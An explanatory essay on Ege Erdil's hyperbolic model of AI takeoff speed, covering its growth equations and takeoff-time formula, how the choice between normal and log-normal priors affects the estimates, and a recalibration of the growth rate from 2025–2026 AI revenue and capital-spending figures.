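# Normal and Log-Normal Priors in AI Takeoff Models

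## Takeoff models and their unknown parameters

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world economy. A takeoff model is a set of equations that estimates how long this period lasts. People build these models mostly to settle whether takeoff will be "slow", with AI changing the economy gradually over years, or "fast", with an AI that reaches general intelligence improving itself so quickly that the world looks different within months or less.

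Models define the start and end of takeoff differently, so their answers are hard to compare. According to the blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson's model puts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them. Ege Erdil's model starts and ends later. It measures takeoff time from when someone deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human effort across the work needed to improve AI, to the date when the output in the equations becomes infinite.

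Erdil set out his model in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, a 2022 essay he entered in the AI Progress Essay Contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* lists it among the winners, out of over 20 entries. Erdil says his data are thin, but the model fits in one line of algebra, so a reader can follow every assumption through to the answer.

The model's parameters are hard to estimate. A forecaster would normally look at past cases, but nobody has observed an AGI, so "the reference class is empty", as Erdil puts it. He thinks other evidence can fill the gap. He uses the growth of the AI industry around 2021 to estimate how fast AGI would improve, and the long history of the world economy to estimate the strength of the feedback. The size of the economy when AGI arrives depends on a date that nobody knows. All of these are proxies, and each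 could be off for its own reason. For instance, the AI of 2021 mostly complemented human researchers, so the rate at which they improved it may not carry over to a system that replaces them.

### Two laws of motion

The model follows a single quantity, x, the output that AI systems can generate. Erdil measures it in units of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, as it stood when he wrote. So x = 1 means AI output as large as the whole world economy of that time. A second quantity, f, is the resources people devote to improving AI, in the same units. While humans do the research, AI output grows at the speed

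dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

Here x does not appear on the right-hand side, so better AI does not speed up the next round of AI research. If people hold f fixed, x rises linearly. Erdil chose this form because, he argues, human effort and time were the main bottleneck when he wrote, even in chip-making, which needs people all along the supply chain.

Once AI can replace those people, the law becomes

dx/dt = r (x + f)^(1+B)

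AI output is now an input to AI research. AI systems contribute directly by searching for better architectures and training procedures, and indirectly by growing the economy that funds the research.

Erdil uses the simpler form dx/dt = r x^(1+B) for the algebra. If f is constant, the two forms are equivalent, because the sum x + f satisfies this equation. From here on, x stands for all the resources used to improve AI, and x(0) for their amount on the day of deployment.

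Dividing the equation by x gives the proportional growth rate, r x^B. At x = 1 this is r, so r = 3 means that a system backed by one world economy grows at a rate of 300% a year. The rate parameter r sets the time scale. Measuring time in seconds instead of years divides r by the number of seconds in a year but doesn't change the shape of the curve. The feedback exponent B sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At B = 0 the growth rate is r at every size, so growth is exponential. At B = 0.5, quadrupling x doubles the growth rate. B has no units, and Erdil takes this as a reason to think that fast and slow self-improving systems might share the same value. He points out that if human history had run a thousand times faster, an economist would still estimate the same B from it.

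The switch from the first law to the second need not happen overnight. Erdil also sketches the ground between them:

dx/dt = r (f + x)^(ρ(1+B)) f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

The new number ρ rises from 0 towards 1 as AI learns to do more of the research. The equation reduces to the first law when ρ is 0 and to the second when ρ is 1. Runaway growth becomes possible before AGI arrives, once ρ passes 1/(1+B), which is two-thirds when B is 0.5. A takeoff time counted from AGI therefore leaves out earlier growth that may already be dramatic. In Erdil's simulations, the economy typically grew by 30% to 70% in the year before the blow-up. He had too little data to estimate how ρ rises. He gave even odds that world output would double over four years before it first doubles within one, which is a common test of a slow takeoff.

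### Solving for the takeoff time

To find out how long growth takes to run away, start from

dx/dt = r x^(1+B)

and move everything that contains x to one side:

x^(−(1+B)) dx = r dt

Integrating the left side from x(0) to x(t), and the right side from 0 to t, gives

(x(0)^(−B) − x(t)^(−B)) / B = r t

Rearranged for x(t), this becomes

x(t) = (x(0)^(−B) − B r t)^(−1/B)

The bracket starts at a positive value and shrinks steadily as time passes. Because it carries a negative power, x(t) grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero. Setting the bracket to zero and solving for t gives the takeoff time:

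t = x(0)^(−B) / (B r)

In this formula, r x(0)^B is the initial growth rate, so the takeoff time equals 1/(B × initial growth rate). Erdil applies this to economic history. If the world economy grew by 0.1% a year around 1 CE, the time from then to the blow-up was 1,000/B years, or 2,000 years if B = 0.5.

This kind of equation has also been used outside AI. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied it to world population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and Erdil takes his value of B from that work.

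### Why infinite output is not a prediction

Mathematicians call the date at which x becomes infinite a singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by then.

It may stop much earlier, as the population version did. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve went to infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and they named Friday 13 November 2026 as the day. It held up for about three decades. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) dates the divergence from the actual population to around 1993, more than thirty years before the predicted singularity. For the start of 2019, the fitted formula gives some 23 billion people (own calculation). On the predicted day, the actual figure was about 8.3 billion, as Geekweek's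 *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) reported. People had begun to have fewer children, which the equation did not account for.

Roodman identifies three factors that the economic version may neglect. First, calculus treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. He writes that this may not matter when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps it does at 1% an hour. Second, the model fixes the shares of output that are invested, although people would surely change their behaviour in an exploding economy. Third, the flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what the planet can produce. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed to zero.

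The takeoff time runs until output becomes infinite, and how much this damages it as a measure depends on how long real output follows the equation. With the values Erdil uses for his first estimate (B = 0.5 and an interval of eight months), output reaches ten times its starting level after about five and a half months and a thousand times after about 7.7 months (own calculations). Growth passes Roodman's 1% an hour only about eight days before the end, when output is already around 850 times its starting level. So if the equation holds until output has grown a few hundredfold, measuring to infinity instead of to some large finite level makes little difference. But if chip factories, power supply or regulation slow growth below the equation's path when output is three times its starting level, the eight months mean very little.

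### The eight-month estimate

For a first estimate Erdil sets B = 0.5 and r = 3, the latter from rough figures for AI revenue and investment in 2021 and 2022. He then supposes that AGI arrives at once and that the world devotes its entire output to improving it, so that x(0) = 1. The formula gives

t = 1 / (0.5 × 3) = 2/3 of a year

or eight months. With these inputs output follows x(t) = (1 − 3t/2)^(−2), and it reaches 2 at t = (2 − √2)/3, about 0.2 years. World output would double in around 70 days. Each later doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so the second needs some 50 days and the third 36 (own calculations).

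Erdil read the result as moderately strong evidence against the fastest scenarios, in which takeoff lasts about a month, provided AGI comes soon. Even with an abrupt jump from no AGI to AGI, takeoff in the equation lasts most of a year. He also called the assumption x(0) = 1 "fishy", because a world that tried to spend everything on AI would drive up the price of chips and engineers and get far less for its money.

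The table starts from his estimate and changes one input at a time. All rows but the first are own calculations from the formula.

| Input changed | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| None (B = 0.5, r = 3, x(0) = 1) | 8 months |
| r = 1 | 2 years |
| r = 9 | 2.7 months |
| r = 0.05 | 40 years |
| B = 0.1 | 3.3 years |
| B = 0.4 | 10 months |
| B = 0.6 | 6.7 months |
| x(0) = 0.1 | 2.1 years |
| x(0) = 10 | 2.5 months |
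| x(0) = 100 | 24 days |

The wait is inversely proportional to the rate parameter, so a third of the rate triples the wait. The value 0.05 in the table is Erdil's conversion of Roodman's estimate for human civilisation, so the formula gives 40 years if AGI improves no faster than human societies have. Starting output, x(0), has a weaker effect, since at B = 0.5 a hundredfold increase shortens the wait only tenfold, but nobody knows x(0) to within a factor of a hundred. Changing B between 0.4 and 0.6 has little effect on the wait, while changing it near zero has a large one.

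Errors in several inputs can also compound. The takeoff time is 6.3 years with r = 1 and x(0) = 0.1, but 26 days with r = 9 and x(0) = 10. The inputs also interact, which a table that varies one input at a time doesn't show. Raising B from 0.4 to 0.6 shortens the takeoff time when x(0) is 1, but lengthens it slightly when x(0) is 0.1, from about 25 months to 26.5, because stronger feedback also slows the start of a system that begins small.

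Putting the average value of an uncertain input into the formula does not give the average takeoff time either. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and the other inputs keep Erdil's values. The average r is 5, which gives a takeoff time of just under five months. But the two possible takeoff times are 24 months and 2.7 months, which average more than 13 months.

### From single numbers to distributions

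The unknowns are the rate parameter r, the feedback exponent B, and the starting output x(0). Erdil splits x(0) into P, the size of GWP when AGI is deployed as a multiple of its size when he wrote, and q, the fraction of GWP that goes into improving AI. He gives r, B, P, and q each a prior so that the result reflects his uncertainty about them.

A prior is a probability distribution that the modeller assigns to an unknown quantity before running the model, based on judgement and the available evidence. For r, the modeller might choose a prior with a median of 3, under which values near 1 and 9 are quite possible and values near 0.05 are very unlikely.

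With several priors, the distribution of the takeoff time is usually too hard to work out by hand, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each prior, uses the model's formula to calculate the takeoff time, and repeats this thousands of times. Because likely values are drawn more often, the share of results that fall within a given range estimates the probability of that range, given the model and the priors.

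Percentiles describe how the sampled takeoff times are distributed. If 10,000 times are sorted from shortest to longest, the 2,500th is the 25th percentile, which means a quarter of the draws are at or below it. The 50th percentile is the median. Erdil's draws had a median of about three months, much shorter than the eight months he got from his single set of inputs.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used the same technique to project GWP from 2019. He ran 10,000 simulated futures, each with random shocks and slightly different parameters, and plotted the results as percentile bands. He drew the parameters from a distribution estimated from historical data, which someone modelling a technology that does not exist yet cannot do. Even so, he noted that the bands left out uncertainty about whether the model had the right structure.

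Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the right probabilities for its inputs. People also disagree about whether a prior can express that kind of ignorance.

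## Which quantities get normal priors and which get log-normal ones

In his essay for Metaculus, Erdil gives the feedback exponent B a normal prior, and he gives the rate parameter r, the size of the economy P and the share q log-normal ones. He does not explain the choice, but it follows a common convention of using log-normal priors for positive quantities known only to within a factor, and normal priors for quantities that could have either sign. Several arguments support this convention, some better than others.

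### The two distributions

A normal distribution is the symmetric bell curve. Its mean μ sets the centre and its standard deviation σ sets the width. The density at a value x is

f(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

A normal distribution puts about 68% of its probability within one σ of the mean, 90% within 1.645σ and 95% within 1.96σ. It extends to infinity in both directions, so it always puts some probability on negative values, though often a negligible amount.

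A positive quantity x has a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm, ln x, has a normal one. To draw a value, a computer draws y from a normal distribution and returns exp(y), which is positive whatever y is. For x above zero the density is

f(x) = 1/(xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ and σ describe ln x, not x. The median of x is exp(μ), and exp(σ) is a factor of error, so about 68% of the probability lies between the median divided by exp(σ) and the median multiplied by it. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, suggest writing such ranges with a "times-divide" sign, by analogy with plus-or-minus.

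### One rate under both priors

Erdil's prior for r has μ = ln 3 and σ = ln 3, so the median is 3 and the factor of error is also 3. The 68% range runs from 1 to 9, and the 90% range from about 0.5 to 18.

A normal prior with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 looks about as vague, but 16% of its draws are negative. With B = 0.5 and x(0) = 1, a rate of −1 gives a takeoff time of −2 years. A simulation would run without an error and sort these negative times below the positive ones, as if they were the fastest takeoffs.

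The log-normal prior avoids this but has an oddity of its own, which is that its mean, median and mode lie far apart:

- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2), about 5.5
- median = exp(μ) = 3
- mode = exp(μ − σ²), about 0.9

A few very large draws pull the mean up, so about 71% of draws fall below it (own calculation). The mode is low because the density measures probability per unit of r. The intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 5 to 10 each span one doubling, but the first is a tenth as wide, so the same probability there gives ten times the density. A modeller who says "my best guess for r is 3" therefore has to say whether 3 is the mean, the median or the mode. If it is the mean, the median under the same σ drops to about 1.6 (own calculation).

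### The case for log-normal priors

The simplest argument for a log-normal prior is that it rules out negative values. An economy or a budget cannot be negative, and Erdil's model assumes that r is positive. The ecoinvent help page *Uncertainties* gives the absence of negative values as an advantage of the log-normal, the most used distribution in ecoinvent's database of products' environmental impacts. In a Monte Carlo run, a negative draw for a pollutant would count as an environmental credit.

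Limpert and Stahel's quick check is to subtract two standard deviations from the mean. If the result is below zero for a quantity that can't be negative, a normal distribution describes it poorly. One of their examples is insulin in rat blood, which a published study summarised as 296 ± 172. Under a normal distribution, the 95% range would be −48 to 640, and 4% of the rats would have negative insulin. Under a log-normal distribution, the range is 87 to 753.

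The normal prior for r above fails the same check. That doesn't show that the log-normal is right, because other distributions are also limited to positive values. The log-normal also excludes zero and makes values close to zero very rare. Erdil's prior puts the chance of a rate below 0.1 at about one in a thousand (own calculation). A modeller who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI-driven research stalls completely would have to add it separately, for example by setting r to zero in 5% of the draws.

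A second argument depends on how uncertain the quantity is. In its guidelines for greenhouse gas inventories, the IPCC (2006), the United Nations' climate science body, gives the rule of thumb that a normal distribution may be reasonable if the standard deviation is below about 0.3 of the mean. If the ratio is large and the quantity can't be negative, a distribution with a long upper tail, such as the log-normal, may suit it better. The IPCC's 2019 refinement of the guidelines bases the choice on whether negative values are possible, whether the range is narrow or covers orders of magnitude, and whether the shape is symmetric.

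The rate parameter needs a wide prior, since Erdil's figures for AI and for human history, 3 and 0.05, differ by a factor of sixty. A log-normal prior treats "ten times too high" and "ten times too low" as equally likely errors, which seems sensible for this kind of uncertainty. When the spread is small, the choice between normal and log-normal hardly matters. A normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 has a 95% range of 0.30 to 0.70, and a log-normal with median 0.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.2 has one of 0.34 to 0.74 (own calculations). A log-normal is also a poor fit when the uncertainty is lopsided even in terms of factors, as when someone thinks r is around 3, could well be 30, but is hardly ever below 1.

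The third argument is about where errors come from. Adding many small independent effects gives a roughly normal distribution, by the central limit theorem. Multiplying them gives a roughly log-normal one, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences* (Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, 2001) describes this contrast between adding and multiplying as the major difference between the two distributions. Limpert and Stahel also argue that multiplicative causes are far more important in general. For instance, the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the product of the concentrations, and cells multiply by doubling. Limpert and Stahel recommend the log-normal as the first choice, "at least as an approximation".

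Their evidence, though, concerns variation among many measured things, such as rats or samples of honey. A prior for r describes one person's uncertainty about a single number, so the theorem helps only if that person's error is a product of many smaller ones. For r this is partly true. Erdil divides the yearly rise in AI revenue by investment raised to the power 1.5, so an error in investment does multiply. If true investment were twice his figure, r would be divided by 2.8 (own calculation). But he gets the rise by subtracting revenue of $50 billion in 2021 from $60 billion in 2022, and errors in a subtraction add. If the true figure for 2021 were $55 billion, r would halve, and if it were $60 billion, r would be zero. The theorem also requires many sources of error, and r has only two or three. Data can't show which distribution is right, since r rests on a single estimate, and the IPCC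 warns that statistical tests usually can't tell which distribution fits even a very small sample.

### Products, powers and units

Log-normal priors also suit the takeoff formula, which consists of products and powers. If X and Y are independent and log-normal, then ln(XY) = ln X + ln Y is a sum of two normal variables and so is normal itself. The medians multiply, and the variances of the logarithms add. Two independent errors of a factor of 3 therefore combine into an error of a factor of 4.7, and not 9 (own calculation). Raising X to a power k multiplies ln X by k, so X^k is log-normal as well. The logarithm of the takeoff time is

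ln t = −B ln x(0) − ln B − ln r

If B is fixed, log-normal priors on P, q and r make t log-normal, because x(0) is the product of P and q. No simulation is needed. With B = 0.5, x(0) = 1 and Erdil's prior for r, the median takeoff time is eight months and the 68% range is 2.7 months to two years (own calculation).

This no longer works once B is uncertain too, because B then multiplies another uncertain quantity, ln x(0), and the product of two normal variables is not normal. It also fails for sums, such as the x + f in Erdil's law for growth after AGI, because the sum of two log-normal variables is not log-normal. Easy algebra is not evidence that r follows a log-normal distribution, and a computer can sample from any of the alternatives just as easily.

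Normal and log-normal priors handle a change of units equally well, so the last argument, that such a change only shifts the log-normal's median, does not favour the log-normal. When a rate of 3 per year becomes 0.25 per month, the median of a log-normal prior falls from 3 to 0.25 and σ stays at ln 3. For a normal prior, the mean and standard deviation are both divided by 12. The log-normal does have an advantage with reciprocals. One modeller may think in growth rates and another in the time an economy takes to grow by a given factor, which is inversely proportional to the rate. A log-normal prior on the rate implies a log-normal prior on the time, with the same σ, whereas the reciprocal of a normal variable is not normal and has two humps.

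Changing the units of output changes more than the median of the prior on r. If x is measured in dollars instead of world economies of about $100 trillion, the same equation needs a rate of r × (10^14)^(−B), so raising B by 0.1 divides the new rate by about 25. With Erdil's prior for B, the new rate is still log-normal, but its log standard deviation rises from 1.1 to 3.4 and it is now correlated with B (own calculation). A modeller who switched to dollars and shifted only the median would therefore be using a different prior. The rate and B can also be independent in one set of units and strongly correlated in another. Treating them as independent is easiest to defend in Erdil's units, where r is the growth rate at today's world output.

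### Building a log-normal from percentiles

Few people can state a log standard deviation from intuition, but many can give a range. If a is the 5th percentile and b the 95th, the parameters are

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / (2 × 1.645)

A log-normal prior with a 90% range of 0.5 to 18 has a median of √(0.5 × 18) = 3, far below the midpoint of 9.25. Its σ is ln(18 / 0.5) / (2 × 1.645) = 1.09, which is almost exactly ln 3, so the range recovers Erdil's prior. An 80% range uses 1.282 instead of 1.645, and a 95% range uses 1.96.

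The research group Epoch AI used this kind of specification in a 2023 model of when transformative AI might arrive. One input was the amount of text an expert judge would have to read to tell an AI system's work from a human expert's. The 80% range for this input was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (fragments of words). The formulas give a median of about 21,000 tokens and a σ of 1.84 (own calculation).

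Some software chooses the distribution for the user. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, a user can enter a range as two numbers joined by "to". A commenter on *What is estimational programming?* understands the documentation to mean that Squiggle treats the numbers as the 5th and 95th percentiles and produces a log-normal distribution if they have the same sign and a normal one if they don't. Moving the lower end from 0.1 to −0.1 would then change the prior from log-normal to normal. The commenter warns against using the shortcut when the program calculates the two ends, because their signs may not be known in advance.

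People sometimes state a median as well as a range. A log-normal has only two parameters, so it can match all three numbers only if the median is the geometric mean of the two ends. For other cases, Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* describes a method that keeps the median and the ratio of the two ends. With a median of 3 and a range of 0.5 to 30, the range becomes 0.39 to 23 (own calculation).

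A stated mean m and standard deviation s call for other formulas, which Saunders (2025), in *A positive constrained hierarchical prior that sparks joy*, recommends to people who build statistical models:

μ = ln(m² / √(m² + s²))

σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

With m = 3 and s = 3, the median is 2.1 and σ is 0.83, which makes the prior narrower than Erdil's. An easy mistake is to use the logarithm of the desired mean as μ, which makes that value the median instead. Saunders also shows that exponentiating a normal variable can produce extreme values when σ is itself uncertain. In his example with μ = 1, the draws have a mean of about 32 and a standard deviation of 502, although 94% of them lie below 16. The mean of such a distribution mostly reflects its few largest draws.

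### Other distributions for positive quantities

Several other distributions exclude negative values, and they differ mainly in their tails. A truncated normal is a normal distribution cut off below zero, with the rest scaled up so that its total probability is 1. A gamma distribution has a density proportional to x^(α−1) exp(−βx), so its upper tail falls off roughly exponentially. An inverse gamma is the distribution of 1/x when x follows a gamma distribution. A log-uniform distribution gives every doubling between two fixed bounds the same probability.

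The table shows each of them fitted to the same 90% range for r, from 0.49 to 18.3, which is the unrounded range of Erdil's log-normal. The last column gives the takeoff time at the median rate, with B = 0.5 and x(0) = 1. I calculated all the figures.

| Prior for r | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile | Median takeoff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 0.10 | 5.7 | 25 | 4 months |
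| Gamma | 0.12 | 4.8 | 27 | 5 months |
| Log-normal | 0.23 | 3.0 | 39 | 8 months |
| Inverse gamma | 0.33 | 1.9 | 73 | 13 months |
| Log-uniform | 0.42 | 3.0 | 21 | 8 months |

Modellers could agree that r has a 90% probability of lying between 0.49 and 18.3 and still differ by a factor of three on the typical takeoff time, because a range this wide leaves a lot undetermined on its own.

Betancourt (2025), in *Prior Models For Positive Spaces*, finds the same ordering with a narrower prior, which puts 98% of the probability between 1 and 10. The gamma gives the most probability to small values and the least to large ones, the inverse gamma does the reverse, and the log-normal falls in between, with the most balanced tails. He recommends the gamma when excluding large values matters more, and the inverse gamma when excluding small ones does. In takeoff models, small values of r mean slow takeoffs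 and large values mean fast ones, so a gamma prior gives more probability to a takeoff that lasts decades, and an inverse gamma to one that lasts days.

The truncated normal fits this range badly. To match it, the underlying normal needs a mean of about −5 and a standard deviation of about 11, which don't describe anyone's belief about r. The truncated density also stays well above zero down to r = 0, where the takeoff time grows without limit, so the mean takeoff time is infinite even though the median is four months. Truncating a normal at zero matters little when almost none of its probability is below zero, but a normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 3 loses 16%, which raises its mean to 3.9 and its median to 3.6.

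The log-uniform has no tails. It gives every doubling within its bounds the same probability and rules out values below 0.40 or above 22. That suits someone who has firm limits and no view about what lies between them, but firm limits are rare for a technology that nobody has observed. Betancourt describes a compromise, which is to exponentiate a variable with lighter tails than the normal. This shrinks both tails but gives the density an awkward shoulder near the upper end of the range.

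The true upper tail might also be heavier than the log-normal's. Under a power law, for example, the chance of exceeding a value falls by a fixed factor each time the value doubles, so extreme values are more likely than under a log-normal. Michael Mitzenmacher writes in a 2004 history, quoted in a reader's comment on Language Log's *One law to rule them all?*, that researchers in many fields have argued repeatedly over whether a power law or a log-normal fits their data better. If large data sets don't settle the question, a modeller with no observations of AGI has little basis for trusting the log-normal's extreme percentiles.

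Shares such as q also need an upper limit, because a log-normal prior allows values above 100%. The beta distribution, with a density proportional to x^(a−1) (1−x)^(b−1), stays between 0 and 1. So does the logit-normal, which puts a normal distribution on the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1−q)). For small shares the odds are almost equal to the share, so the logit-normal behaves like a log-normal near zero and differs mainly in keeping the upper tail below 1. The beta has a heavier tail towards zero. The upper limit matters little for a share that is sure to be tiny. For example, Epoch AI puts a log-normal on the largest percentage of world output that people might spend on training one AI system, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%. About one draw in 6,500 exceeds 100% (own calculation).

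### Where a normal prior fits better

A normal prior is the natural choice for a quantity that can have either sign. Epoch AI's prior for the growth of the world economy is normal, with mean 2.6% a year and standard deviation 1.7%, cut off at −1%. The standard deviation is two-thirds of the mean, which would fail the IPCC's rule of thumb for a positive quantity, but economic growth can be negative. World output falls every year in about 5% of the draws (own calculation), which a log-normal prior would not allow.

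Exponents also get normal priors. If B is negative in the growth equation, the growth rate falls as output rises and no blow-up occurs. A log-normal prior on B would rule this out by assuming that feedback speeds up growth, which people disagree about. An exponent also already acts on a logarithmic scale. Adding 0.1 to B multiplies the growth rate by 1.26 when x is 10 and by 1.58 when x is 100, so additive errors in B become multiplicative errors in growth. Epoch AI uses normal priors for the exponents in its scaling law, an equation for how an AI model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. Those priors have means of 0.34 and 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

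Erdil's prior for B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.2, which meets the IPCC's rule. A normal distribution permits a negative exponent, but this one is so narrow that fewer than one draw in three million is negative (own calculation). A wider normal would produce negative draws more often, and draws near zero would need special care because the takeoff formula divides by B.

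## The growth-rate parameter

Erdil estimated r from 2021 and 2022 AI industry figures, using his pre-AGI law, dx/dt = r f^(1+B), with B set to 0.5. He took AI revenue as x and AI investment as f.

### The estimate of 2022

The sources in Erdil's essay for Metaculus measured different things. The market research firm Gartner put revenue from AI software at $51 billion in 2021, growing 14.1% a year. Tortoise Intelligence, a data company, put total AI investment at $77.5 billion in 2021, up from $36 billion the year before. The OECD counted over $75 billion of investment in AI start-ups in 2020. Erdil's own figure for training large models alone was only $1 billion to $10 billion in 2021.

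From these he settled on round numbers: revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of $100 billion in 2021. World output was about $100 trillion, so revenue grew by 10^(−4) of world output in a year and f was 10^(−3). This gives

r = 10^(−4) / (10^(−3))^1.5 = √10 ≈ 3.2

which he rounded to 3. The rounding of the inputs made little difference. With Gartner's growth rate applied to $51 billion, r would be 2.3, and with Tortoise's investment figure it would be 4.6 (own calculations).

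However, the value of 3 for r is mostly extrapolated. In Erdil's figures, a dollar of investment went with 10 cents of revenue growth in an industry a thousandth the size of the world economy. The model multiplies this by f^(−B), a factor of thirty, to estimate that a dollar would bring about three dollars of growth if the industry were as large as the world economy. This factor depends entirely on B, so a modeller who changes B should change r as well.

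### A tenfold error in investment

The estimate of r scales as f^(−(1+B)), so at B = 0.5 a tenfold error in investment changes r by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. If investment in 2021 was actually $10 billion, r is 100 and the takeoff lasts a week instead of eight months. If it was $1 trillion, r is 0.1 and the takeoff lasts 20 years (own calculations).

A tenfold error is plausible because the answer depends on what counts as AI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a version of this problem in a comment on the essay. Erdil had estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost between $100 million and $1 billion in total. He used a multiplier from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated that developing a large model costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. Gwern objected that OpenAI "didn't even have $1b to spend" on GPT-3, and recalled Sam Altman, the company's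 head, putting the total at around $20 million. He thought Cotra's multiplier assumed an older way of working, in which researchers train a big system and then train it again from scratch. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained tiny models to predict how performance would scale and then did one large run, so Gwern thought a multiplier of two or three was much more reasonable.

Erdil accepted that Gwern probably knew more about the costs, but $20 million still seemed low to him, since he estimated it would pay 100 people for only about 120 working days each. His main reply was that he had used GPT-3 only as an example, because it was the one model for which he could find revenue estimates. He thought such growth laws work much better with total investment in a field, because a developer with a small share of the spending still benefits from everyone else's work. He had therefore used high figures for very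 general notions of AI, and he conceded that they did not represent the frontier of research.

The objection does not affect the estimate of 3, which does not use the cost of GPT-3. It does show how much r can vary when someone calibrates the model on a single system. Suppose GPT-3's revenue went from zero to $200 million in a year, which was roughly Erdil's estimate of its annual revenue. With his range for the cost, r is between 63 and 2,000. With Gwern's $20 million, r is about 22,000 and the takeoff from x(0) = 1 lasts 47 minutes (own calculations).

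That number isn't credible, as Erdil explains in his reply. If ten equal companies share a field's investment and revenue growth, the formula gives each of them an r about 3.2 times that of the field as a whole, so the law can't hold for both the field and each company with the same r. Using totals is sensible if companies learn from one another, but it still leaves open what counts as part of the field. The AI software market of 2021 consisted largely of products that had little to do with the systems most likely to lead to AGI.

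### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to Erdil's revenue source is the AI software line in Gartner's (2026) forecast. It shows $282.9 billion for 2025 and $453.2 billion for 2026, a rise of $170 billion. These are market estimates, not audited accounts, and the 2026 figure is a forecast from May.

The categories also change between forecasts. Eight months earlier, Gartner (2025) had split AI software into application software and infrastructure software, with their combined total rising by $201 billion between 2025 and 2026. The older table lists $283 billion for AI services in 2025, while the newer one lists $436 billion. When a software company adds an AI feature to an old product, some existing revenue may be reclassified as AI revenue, which would raise r without any improvement in AI.

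Company accounts are more reliable but cover much less of the industry. Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Auditors have to check the yearly figures in an S-1, but usually not the half-year ones. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion comes from an audited statement leaked to the press, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figure as "reported, not filed". Together, the two companies' 2025 revenue was $17.7 billion, which is more than the $15.5 billion Gartner gives for all AI models, so Gartner must put part of it under other headings or measure it differently.

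Many of the larger numbers in the news are unaudited run rates, which take recent revenue, often a single month's, and scale it up to a year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts a run rate of $65 billion to about $5.4 billion a month, and notes that the run rate is a projection. Run rates suit the model in one respect, because x(t) is the rate of output at a given moment and a yearly total lags behind it when growth is fast. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* has Anthropic's run rate rising by $8 billion, from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its yearly revenue rose by $4.2 billion. Using run rates would therefore nearly double an r calibrated on Anthropic.

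Growth rates are easy to over-extrapolate. Anthropic left the run-rate figure in its S-1 blank (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*), and its growth slowed in the third quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

### Investment and the new value of r

The most commonly quoted figure for investment is the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) totals the companies' guidance for 2026 at between $720 billion and $740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $118.2 trillion for 2025 and projects $126.3 trillion for 2026, at market exchange rates.

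With $730 billion of investment and Gartner's $170 billion of revenue growth, f is 5.8 × 10^(−3), revenue growth is 1.35 × 10^(−3), and

r = 1.35 × 10^(−3) / (5.8 × 10^(−3))^1.5 ≈ 3.1

This is almost exactly the value from 2022. A more cautious estimate, using $725 billion of investment and a round $100 billion of revenue growth, gives 1.8. Erdil paired one year's investment with the revenue growth that followed, and doing the same with Gartner's forecast for 2027 gives 3.3. These values all use the 2026 world economy as the unit of output. In Erdil's units they are about a tenth lower, which hardly matters here (own calculations).

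Capital spending is not the quantity Erdil used in 2022, and it could overstate or understate f. The agreement may therefore be less impressive than it looks, even though revenue growth was seventeen times his figure and investment about seven times.

The $730 billion estimate is too high in that f should include only the resources that go into improving AI. Most of the four companies' spending went on chips and server sites, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Those sites also answer customers' queries and run ordinary cloud services. They last for years, so their purchase price overstates the resources used in the year of purchase. If only a quarter of the $730 billion counts as research effort, r rises eightfold to 25 (own calculation).

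The figure omits researchers' pay and spending by every other company, which biases it downward. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and reports that the five firms spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. SpaceX planned to spend another $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua. Gartner's worldwide figure for AI infrastructure is $1.43 trillion for 2026, which gives an r of 1.1.

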